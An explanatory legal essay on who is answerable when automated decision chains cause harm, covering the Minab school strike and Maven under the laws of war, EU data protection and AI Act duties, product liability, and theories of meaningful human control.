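The rule of *distinction* requires armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building that met this test in 2012 as part of a naval base must meet it again on the day of the attack. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a school for military purposes, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

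The rule of *proportionality*, in Article 51, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It gave the pupils at Minab very little protection, because an officer who believes a building is an empty barracks will expect few or no civilian deaths. Just Security points out that such a calculation can satisfy the rule on its face while resting on a false premise.

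When a chain of automated systems starts with a bad record, the most important duties are the *precautions in attack* in Article 57. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. Amnesty International (2026) gives the example of striking at night, when the school would have been empty. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. Article 57 also imposes a general duty of *constant care* to spare civilians, which Just Security reads as applying throughout planning and execution, not only at the moment of approval.

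A recommendation from Maven can't count as verification if it is based on the same database entry that everyone else used. Just Security warns that software may give an old entry a "false aura of analytical confidence", leading staff to count one piece of evidence as two.

What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. The ground commander at Barisha may have had a minute or two to decide about an unknown car. The officers who prepared the strike on Minab were dealing with a building that couldn't move and that satellites could photograph freely. According to Just Security, their use of years-old data is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible.

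It is less clear whether an armed force can rely on a staff shortage that it created. If one specialist in civilian harm has 1,000 targets to review, she cannot feasibly review them all properly. But the commander could feasibly strike 300 on the first day and leave the rest until someone has reviewed them. Article 57 is addressed to the people who decide on the attack, so the commander's options seem to be the right measure of what is feasible. Otherwise a military could reduce its legal duties by cutting staff, or by buying software that finds targets faster than staff can check them.

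### Who plans and who decides?

The Protocol does not define "plan or decide upon", and states have disagreed about how far down the ranks the phrase extends. When Switzerland joined, it declared that the duties in that part of Article 57 bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above. It withdrew the declaration in 2005.

Clearly, the commander who approved the strike on Minab decided on it, and the Central Command officers who turned the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry into coordinates planned it. In Just Security's view, they and the military lawyers share a duty to verify the target, and the agency's label does not relieve any of them of that duty.

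It is harder to say whether analysts count as planning an attack. The analyst who noticed the changes at the school in 2019 did not, because there was no attack to plan. An analyst who assembles the file on a particular building for the first night of a war is in a different position, because the commander may see little else. A sensible test is whether someone is working on a specific attack and shaping the choice of target, whatever their rank or job title. The duty of constant care is broader, because its text names no particular group of people and covers military operations as a whole. It could therefore apply to those who maintain a target database during a war, although it is much less specific about what they must do.

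On this approach, a software supplier does not normally plan an attack. Palantir's engineers built a tool that the military used for thousands of targets, and nothing published suggests that they chose the school. A company's staff might count as planning an attack if they sat with targeting officers during a campaign and adjusted which sites the system ranked first. A supplier's employee could in theory be guilty of assisting a war crime, but the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires the person to have acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Failing to build a check for old data does not show that purpose.

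The law applies to the software mainly through the state that buys it. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Lawyers disagree about whether a program that only recommends targets falls under this article. If it does, a state bound by the article would have to find out what the program checks before relying on it. A good review should then catch misunderstandings like the one Bloomberg's sources described, in which staff thought Maven would flag stale intelligence.

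### What each kind of liability requires

Breaking these rules and committing a crime are separate matters, and they differ mainly in what somebody must have known or intended.

| Kind of liability | Who answers | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | No individual's guilt, though on the US view a reasonable mistake in good faith is not a breach |
| War crime under the Rome Statute | An individual | Intent and knowledge, unless the rule for a particular crime differs |
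| War crime under customary law, as the UN mission applied it | An individual | Recklessness, meaning awareness of a substantial risk |
| Command responsibility under the Rome Statute | A superior whose subordinates committed a crime | For a military commander, "should have known" is enough; a civilian superior must have known or consciously disregarded clear information |
| Dereliction of duty under US military law | A member of the armed forces | Negligence is enough |

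State responsibility is the easiest kind to apply when a long chain of people and systems leads to an attack. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States joined, makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation where the case demands it. The same state is responsible whether the analyst, the lawyer or the commander made the mistake, and it is also responsible for an attack it carries out on a program's recommendation. Human Rights Watch could therefore conclude, before anyone knew which officer had done what, that the United States had broken the laws of war. Its statement on the military's preliminary findings, *Iran*, added that the government owed the victims full reparation and had to investigate, and prosecute where appropriate.

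A war crime requires an individual who acted with criminal intent. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects, so an officer who attacks a school in the sincere belief that it is a barracks lacks the required intent. Customary law is arguably stricter on attackers. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2003 *Galić* judgement that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly, but not negligently. Human Rights Watch likewise describes criminal intent as acting "deliberately or recklessly".

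Command responsibility can make people far back in a chain liable, but only if a subordinate committed a crime. Just Security describes the knowledge test as actual knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, but Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors. For military commanders, it is enough that they should have known about the crime, so they are easier to convict than Just Security suggests. If people further down the chain were careless but committed no crime, the commander is not liable under this rule, though he could still be guilty because of his own decisions.

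Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, wilfully or through negligence. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the person meant to hit a school, but would have to tie the failure to a particular individual. Just Security reads the charge as applying only to people in uniform, which excludes civilian analysts, Palantir's engineers and the defense secretary who cut the civilian-harm staff.

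### Carelessness or recklessness at Minab

Just Security concluded that failing to verify the building's status breached the duty to take precautions, whether or not the strike also breached the rule of distinction. It doubted that anyone had committed a war crime, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known the building was a school. It also thought command responsibility unlikely unless evidence emerged that commanders had been "specifically warned of the misclassification".

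CNN's later report that senior officers had bypassed alerts about old intelligence weakens that assumption but doesn't overturn it, because the alerts concerned the age of the records, not the use of the building. Just Security's doubts therefore still apply to a crime that requires knowledge. The alerts matter a great deal for recklessness, because someone who reads and understands a warning but goes ahead anyway has knowingly taken a risk. They also strengthen the case for dereliction, since an officer who was told to re-verify a target and didn't can hardly claim he didn't know about the duty.

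How large a risk the commanders took depends on whether one considers a single target or the whole list. Suppose that 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets carried such an alert, and that one in a hundred of those entries was wrong. An officer who approved one of them took a 1% risk of hitting something civilian, which he might honestly call small. A commander who approved all 300 should have expected three wrong targets. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one was

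1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95%. The law generally assesses attacks one at a time, and it seems unsettled whether near certainty about a list amounts to awareness of a substantial risk at each building on it. The question will become more pressing as software makes the lists longer.

YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports the UN mission's finding that there was a brief interval between the missiles, which could also change the assessment. If an officer saw the first impact and could still have stopped the second missile, the duty to suspend the attack applied, and that officer may have had the specific warning that Just Security found missing. If nobody could redirect the missiles after launch, the attackers had to take every precaution beforehand.

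### The UN mission's finding

The mission, three independent experts appointed through the UN Human Rights Council, published report A/HRC/63/61 on 17 September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. It reached the same finding about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day as the first attack, which killed 22 civilians. US Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

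The mission found that the school building in Minab was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or collateral damage from the strikes on the naval base. It judged that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the building's status went beyond negligence. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report, the mission wrote that the US had attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the US acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness".

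Reuters also reports that, according to the mission, the US had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it well enough. The Associated Press and UN News accounts of the mission's report don't mention this. If it is right, the attackers had a second piece of information to check besides the old label, and the fault could lie partly in a source unrelated to the target database.

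Some lawyers who sharply criticise the US campaign were not persuaded by the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects that reasoning, although the post expresses no doubt that the US committed war crimes during the conflict. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) summarises the finding as an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure of verification, and thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

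One difficulty is that cruise missiles that hit the exact building their users chose aren't "indiscriminate" in the ordinary sense. Article 51 defines indiscriminate attacks more broadly, to include any "not directed at a specific military objective", and the school was not one. But if that were enough, every mistaken attack on a civilian building would be indiscriminate, however carefully the attackers had checked. The mission's argument works better if the failure to check made the attack indiscriminate, because a force that doesn't find out what its targets are isn't really distinguishing between them. Even so, the Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so the mission's finding rests on customary law. That explains much of its disagreement with Just Security, which mostly applied the Statute's stricter requirement of intent.

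Another problem is that the mission found "the United States" reckless, whereas a criminal court would need a person who was aware of the risk. The analyst in 2019 knew that the site had changed but not that anyone would attack it seven years later. The commanders reportedly knew that data was old, but perhaps nothing about this building. The staff who trusted Maven may have known neither. Together they had all the information needed to recognise the danger, and it is reasonable to hold the state responsible for failing to combine it, but a court could not convict any one of them on the basis of what the others knew.

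The evidence is also incomplete. The mission stated that the US had not answered its requests for information or fully disclosed the results of its own inquiry. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Records of who saw the alerts, and what information they contained about this target, would do more to settle whether anyone was reckless than further argument about definitions.

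The US government rejected the findings outright. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report, quotes White House spokesperson Anna Kelly as saying that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department dismissed the report on the grounds that the US had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, which it accuses of anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. These objections concern the institution and don't address whether anyone verified the target. President Trump had said in June that nobody intentionally attacked a girls' school. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the mission's accusation, which was of recklessness rather than deliberate murder.

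The UN mission called for compensation and independent investigations, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), but its report is not binding. Neither Iran nor the US belongs to the International Criminal Court. The court could act if Iran accepted its jurisdiction, but that would also expose Iranian officials to prosecution for the crimes against humanity that the mission found in the same report. The UN Security Council could refer the case instead, but the US has a veto there. The remaining option is the US military's own inquiry. The Pentagon appointed a general from outside Central Command to lead it, according to *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026). This makes the inquiry more independent of the officers who ran the campaign, but the military is still investigating its own strike.

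### Why the talks on autonomous weapons leave out Maven

States have discussed AI in weapons for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The working definition in those talks covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Maven falls outside this definition because a person approves its recommendations. That is true whether the person has ten seconds or ten days to decide, and even if they have no evidence besides the recommendation itself.

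American policy makes a similar distinction. The Pentagon's January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. But the directive applies to weapon systems, not to software that recommends a building for attack. The missiles that hit the school would also raise few questions under it, because people had selected their target.

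The Geneva talks reached their deadline at a five-day review conference in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account that clearly favours a treaty. A clear majority of states initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen supported a one-year deadline. But the conference decides by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. Russia had already held up the agenda on the first day, and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

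The text became weaker during the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all the operative parts, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts of that phrase, and by half past three they were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Løvold blames the United States and Russia jointly for weakening the text, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the result to opposition from big arms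 producers, including both countries.

The outcome in Geneva changes less for decision-support systems than the disappointment there might suggest. Even the protocol that the majority wanted would probably not have covered Maven unless the negotiators had also widened the definition. Widening it would have been difficult, because a rule broad enough to cover any program that helps choose a target could also cover a digital map or a spreadsheet.

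The law of war also covers decision support. Article 57 applies to an attack whether the target came from a program, a spy or a paper list, and opponents of a treaty can fairly point out that existing law already prohibited the strike on the school. But Article 57 doesn't set a maximum age for satellite images or a minimum time for reviewing a file. Each military decides what was feasible, and it usually holds the records anyone else would need to judge that decision.

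## Who is answerable under civil and administrative law?

Like the military, banks, police forces and software companies hold the records of their own decisions, but outside the military, people can sometimes make an organisation hand those records over. In the European Union, whether they can depends partly on which organisation in the chain legally made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on this question in a 2023 case about a refused loan.

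### A score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose which facts it had used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

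Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ would have had no effective way to get the score explained. According to the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA could have explained it but would have had no duty to, while the lender might have had the duty but generally lacked the information.

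The court closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to ask for human intervention and contest the result. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, points out that this extends Article 22 to companies that merely supply scores. The supplier is still covered if a bank clerk signs off on the final decision.

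The phrase "draws strongly" differs from a high pass rate, which counts only wrong outputs. A bank can also have good reasons to follow a score often. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If its staff decided from payslips without looking at the scores, the bank did not rely on SCHUFA. A court would learn more about reliance by comparing the bank's decisions on applicants with similar payslips and different scores.

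The law is harder to apply to longer chains. Suppose a credit agency sends its score to a broker, whose program combines it with two other agencies' scores and gives the bank a single rating. The bank refuses nearly everyone with a low rating, so the broker's rating is a decision. But if one agency's score would change the rating in only a few cases, that agency may fall outside Article 22. The broker could then explain how it weighted the three scores but not how that agency calculated its score, and the same gap would reappear one step earlier in the chain. The case before the court involved only three parties, and the court didn't rule on this situation.

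The GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate applies earlier in the chain, because it covers every organisation that controls the data, whatever later programs do with it. It would cover a mistake like the bail clerk's wrong digit if a bank or employer made it. Police and criminal courts come under a separate EU directive, which similarly restricts purely automated decisions. The SCHUFA reasoning could apply to a bail score, but the judgment did not decide that.

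### What the company has to explain

In February 2025, the court ruled on what explanations must contain. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the case, C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. According to the judgment, published on BAILII, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her showed very good credit. Its only explanation was that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

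The court held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

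That kind of explanation could have been very useful to the man in the bail case. If someone had told him how much lower his score would have been without the missed appointment, he would have known at once which record to dispute. It's also much easier to provide than an account of the model's inner workings. It would be less useful to somebody whose score depended on fifty small factors.

A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. The ruling overrode an Austrian provision that generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret.

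The procedure is slow, however. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and more than five years later CK was still trying to enforce that decision. Such a delay may be tolerable for a phone contract, but a detained person would need the explanation within days for it to shorten the detention.

### Duties before anyone is hurt

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. It places most duties for high-risk systems on the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it professionally. Under the current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. The provider must also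 enable them to stay aware of automation bias, so under the Act providers should expect excessive trust in their systems.

Deployers' duties are in Article 26, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

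These rules cover some of the conditions for good review but leave others vague. "Support" might include enough time for each case, but the Act sets no minimum and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Even if a provider built an excellent review screen, the bail office could still allow only forty seconds per name. Deployers must also use input data that is relevant and sufficiently representative. The clerk's false record would arguably have met both requirements, so the GDPR's accuracy rule, or its police equivalent, would help more.

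The duties can also move from one company to another. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways to become the provider of somebody else's system:

- putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifying a high-risk system;
- changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

If a police force bought a program that matches names to addresses for parcel deliveries and adapted it to assess suspects, the force could become the provider. The original company would then no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. The 2026 amendments added these details.

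However, the original company owes none of this cooperation if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. That is fair to a small developer who never wanted police customers. But it also means that one sentence in a licence could keep information about known failure modes from the people who most need it, even if the company suspects that customers ignore the sentence. The rules on modification still need working out, and *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report from the European think tank CERRE, describes guidelines on them as still in preparation.

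### Two people for a face match, with exceptions

Article 14 has a special rule for systems that identify people at a distance, typically by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Article 12 requires the system's log to identify those people, so an investigator could later find out who confirmed a false match.

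EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match is most likely to lead to detention, if they consider the check disproportionate. The exception is not limited to emergencies, although there is a reasonable argument for some flexibility, since a small border post may have only one officer on duty at night. The check is also weaker than it sounds, because two people can verify a match separately using the same evidence.

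Police must also ask a court or a similar authority for permission when they search recorded images for a suspect or convicted person, within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need permission to first identify a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. The searches that led to Robert Williams and Angela Lipps would probably have fallen under this exception, since police were trying to identify the person in a picture.

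The Act also forbids police decisions that are "based solely" on such a match and have an adverse legal effect. This rule has no exception and might have helped Lipps. It is less clear whether the rule would have helped Williams, because a court would have to decide whether the line-up counted as something more than the match.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, but it postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as policing and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities to enforce them were lacking.

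Military targeting is permanently outside the Act, because Article 2 excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company does the work. A European army could therefore use a system like Maven without meeting any of the duties above. But a company that sold the same software to a police force would have to comply for that use.

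### When a later act breaks the chain

Someone who wants compensation usually has to rely on the law of negligence or product liability. In negligence, the careless act must be a but-for cause of the harm, and the harm must also be closely enough connected to the act to justify liability. American lawyers call this second requirement *proximate cause*. Courts mostly ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the kind of risk that made the conduct careless. The test depends little on how much time passed or how many links were in the chain.

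*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) applies this to AI, arguing that a developer need not have foreseen the particular output, as long as its decisions made that category of output a foreseeable risk. This seems right, because otherwise the makers of unpredictable systems would almost never be liable. Liability then depends largely on how broadly one describes the category. Every developer can foresee a category as broad as model error, while few could foresee that a digit typed on a Monday would lead to nine days in a cell. "A false record may produce a false arrest" is probably about the right level of detail for a company that sells risk scores to a bail office.

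A later act can relieve the earlier party of liability if it is independent and unforeseeable enough. American courts often call such an act a *superseding cause*. A later person's carelessness usually isn't enough by itself, and it doesn't relieve the earlier party if the risk of that mistake was one of the reasons the earlier party should have taken care. Deliberate or criminal acts relieve the earlier party more often, though a company whose weak security let a criminal in may still be liable.

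The British case *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) offers a close parallel to the approval step. A woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty to consumers when its goods reach them with no reasonable possibility of "intermediate examination". Later courts made clear that the chance of an inspection protects the manufacturer only if it was reasonable to expect an inspection that would reveal the defect. Someone looking at the outside of the bottle couldn't see the snail, and a reviewer who sees only a score is in much the same position.

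A later program is even less likely to break the chain of causation. The bail office's filter does what its owner configured it to do, and a supplier that knows about the filter can hardly claim the result was unforeseeable.

### The surgeon who did not open the file

In the kidney operation that followed a wrong cancer label, suppose the supplier's tests had shown that the model mislabels this type of growth in 8 of 100 cases, but its instructions mentioned only an overall accuracy of 96%. The surgeon opened neither the biopsy report nor the second scan, though both were in the patient's file.

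Both the wrong label and the surgeon's neglect are but-for causes. The patient will argue that the supplier should have disclosed the 8% because a busy surgeon might otherwise trust the label. A warning should have reduced the risk that the surgeon wouldn't check, so the surgeon's failure to do so probably doesn't relieve the supplier of liability. The research on automation bias, including the mammogram experiment, supports the patient's case, because a supplier of medical AI can't easily claim that it never expected a specialist to go along with an error.

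The supplier has a better argument about the warning. If the surgeon never reads instructions, a warning in them would not have prevented the operation, so the supplier's failure to warn was not a but-for cause. The patient would then have to argue that selling a model with this error rate was careless even with a warning, or that the supplier should have displayed the warning next to the label, where the surgeon would have seen it.

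Either of two changes to the facts could free the supplier from liability. If it had plainly told the hospital never to operate on the basis of this label without a biopsy, it might have met its duty of care. American courts reason similarly about prescription drugs, where a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor usually doesn't have to warn the patient. If the surgeon had read the biopsy, known the growth was harmless and operated anyway to collect a fee, a court would very likely treat the surgeon's decision as a superseding cause.

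On the original facts, a jury might set the damages at $500,000 and assign 30% of the fault to the supplier and 70% to the surgeon. In some American states, the supplier would owe only $150,000 and the surgeon only $350,000. In others, the patient could collect the full amount from either party, who would then have to recover the other's share from them. Hilbert notes that courts have always divided fault by a rule instead of determining each party's exact probability of causing the harm.

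### New rules on proof and excuses

Patients rarely have access to a supplier's test results, a problem the EU's new Product Liability Directive addresses. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

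The directive also makes those two things easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of that defect. In technically complex cases where proof is excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

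Under another provision, which matters at least as much for chains of systems and people, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If the kidney model was defective and helped to cause the operation, the supplier could owe the patient full compensation despite the surgeon's neglect, and would have to pursue the surgeon or hospital separately. The supplier could still argue that the surgeon alone caused the damage, but that is much harder than arguing over each party's share of responsibility.

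The directive doesn't cover several of the losses described earlier. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. A customer whose family photos vanished could claim, but Jer Crane couldn't claim for his company's booking database. Nine days in a cell are not covered unless they also caused personal injury. Postponing the AI Act also weakens the directive, because a patient can't rely on a breach of Article 14 to establish a defect until that article's duties apply, although rules specific to medical devices already apply.

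California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company whose agent deletes a customer's files can't defend itself by blaming the agent, which nobody can sue. The law does not make the company liable, however. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was at fault, so the kidney model's supplier could still blame the surgeon.

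### Suppliers as their customers' agents

In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American discrimination case, the plaintiff is trying to hold a software supplier liable as an agent of the employers that are its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after applying. Workday replied that it was not the employer, but federal discrimination law also covers an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring decisions to Workday's software.

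Workday, the defendant, is the software's supplier, and the judge decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could make it an agent. Hilbert overstates this ruling by writing that the company deploying the software "was held liable". In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, again without finding that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

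The reasoning resembles that in SCHUFA, because both courts were willing to look past the customer's formal decision if the supplier's program had effectively made it. On this theory, a company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent, even if employers used them to sort candidates, because it doesn't help choose whom to reject. The theory also leaves the employer liable, so a finding against Workday wouldn't excuse its customers.

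Hilbert points out that it is unclear whether agency law applies to a company that only trained the underlying model. Other kinds of claim may apply to such a company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, Google did not run the chatbot but remained a defendant in 2025 because it had allegedly contributed the basic technology while knowing the risks.

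### Claims against governments and their contractors

Many of the people harmed in the earlier cases can't use these rules because the defendant is a government. The US can be sued only where it has agreed to be. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over much ordinary negligence by federal employees, but it excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, from combat in wartime or from many policy choices. The families at Minab therefore cannot use it, even with strong evidence of carelessness.

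Americans wrongly arrested by local police have a better chance but still face obstacles. A detective can claim *qualified immunity*, which blocks damages unless the officer violated a constitutional right that was already clearly established. A city cannot claim that immunity, but under federal civil rights law it is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, not simply because it employs the detective. Lawyers for someone in Lipps's position therefore have a reason to look earlier in the chain, for the rule or lack of training that let detectives treat a match as proof.

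Contractors sometimes share the government's protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot argued that his son had drowned after a crash because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

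If somebody sued Palantir over Maven and the court applied this test, much would depend on whether the Pentagon had specified how the software should treat old intelligence or left that to the company. The duty to warn gives contractors a reason to disclose faults, but it covers only dangers they actually know about. A supplier that never tested its software on outdated records, and so didn't know how it handled them, would have had no duty to disclose the problem.

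## Where in the chain should human control be required?

Most of the law described so far determines who is responsible for a harm after it happens. Lawmakers, armed forces and companies can also require human control beforehand, but they then have to decide what counts as control and who in the chain must have it.

### Tracking and tracing

The campaign group Article 36 helped popularise the demand for *meaningful human control*. Its principle is that people, not computers, should keep control of decisions about lethal force and therefore remain morally responsible for them. Many governments liked the phrase, but few could explain what an engineer would have to build to satisfy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide that explanation in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

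Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop the process from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can stop it from being the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to a whole arrangement of people, software and procedures.

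Their *tracking* condition requires the arrangement to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, "no matter how many system levels" lie between a person and the effects, and to the facts those reasons depend on. For example, the system should detect children at a target if and only if they are there, and its behaviour should change when the commander's reasons change.

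Getting the right answer isn't enough, because a system can do so by tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that told wolves from huskies very well by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends mainly on whether a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, and less on a causal connection between them. This differs from the usual engineering idea of control. The bail officer's button connects her causally to the arrest, but if she sees only the score, her click can't vary with whether the man really missed his appointment.

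The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. That person need not be near the harm in time or space. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of control at the moment of a crash, but the responsibility goes back to the decision to drink.

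Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one of the two requirements, so nobody satisfies the condition. The condition is partly preventive, because someone who meets both requirements has the knowledge and the motive to step in before anything goes wrong.

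### Three chains under the two conditions

The chain that led to the school at Minab fails the tracking condition. The database entry and Maven's recommendation would presumably have been the same if the building had still been a barracks, so neither depended on whether it was a school. Whether the chain also fails tracing depends on which account is right. If staff wrongly expected Maven to flag old intelligence while Palantir regarded the data as someone else's job, the case closely resembles the one with the programmers and commanders. If senior officers knowingly bypassed alerts, they may well have had both the understanding and the responsibility that tracing requires. The chain would still have lacked meaningful human control, which requires both tracking and tracing, but it would be much clearer whom to hold responsible.

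The immigration agency's risk program is a harder test. Once it could no longer recommend release, its recommendation stopped depending on whether a person was dangerous or likely to flee, so it failed to track the reasons that were supposed to decide who was released. But if the agency's managers wanted to stop releases, the program tracked their reasons very well, and whoever ordered the change understood what it would do.

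Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result. In their example, a commander seeking a military advantage knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and they conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control. They consider such control necessary for a system to be good, but not sufficient. Their position is philosophically reasonable, and it at least identifies who is to blame. But meaningful human control is clearly not enough as a legal safeguard, since a law that required nothing more might not have helped the low-risk people whom the New York office kept in detention.

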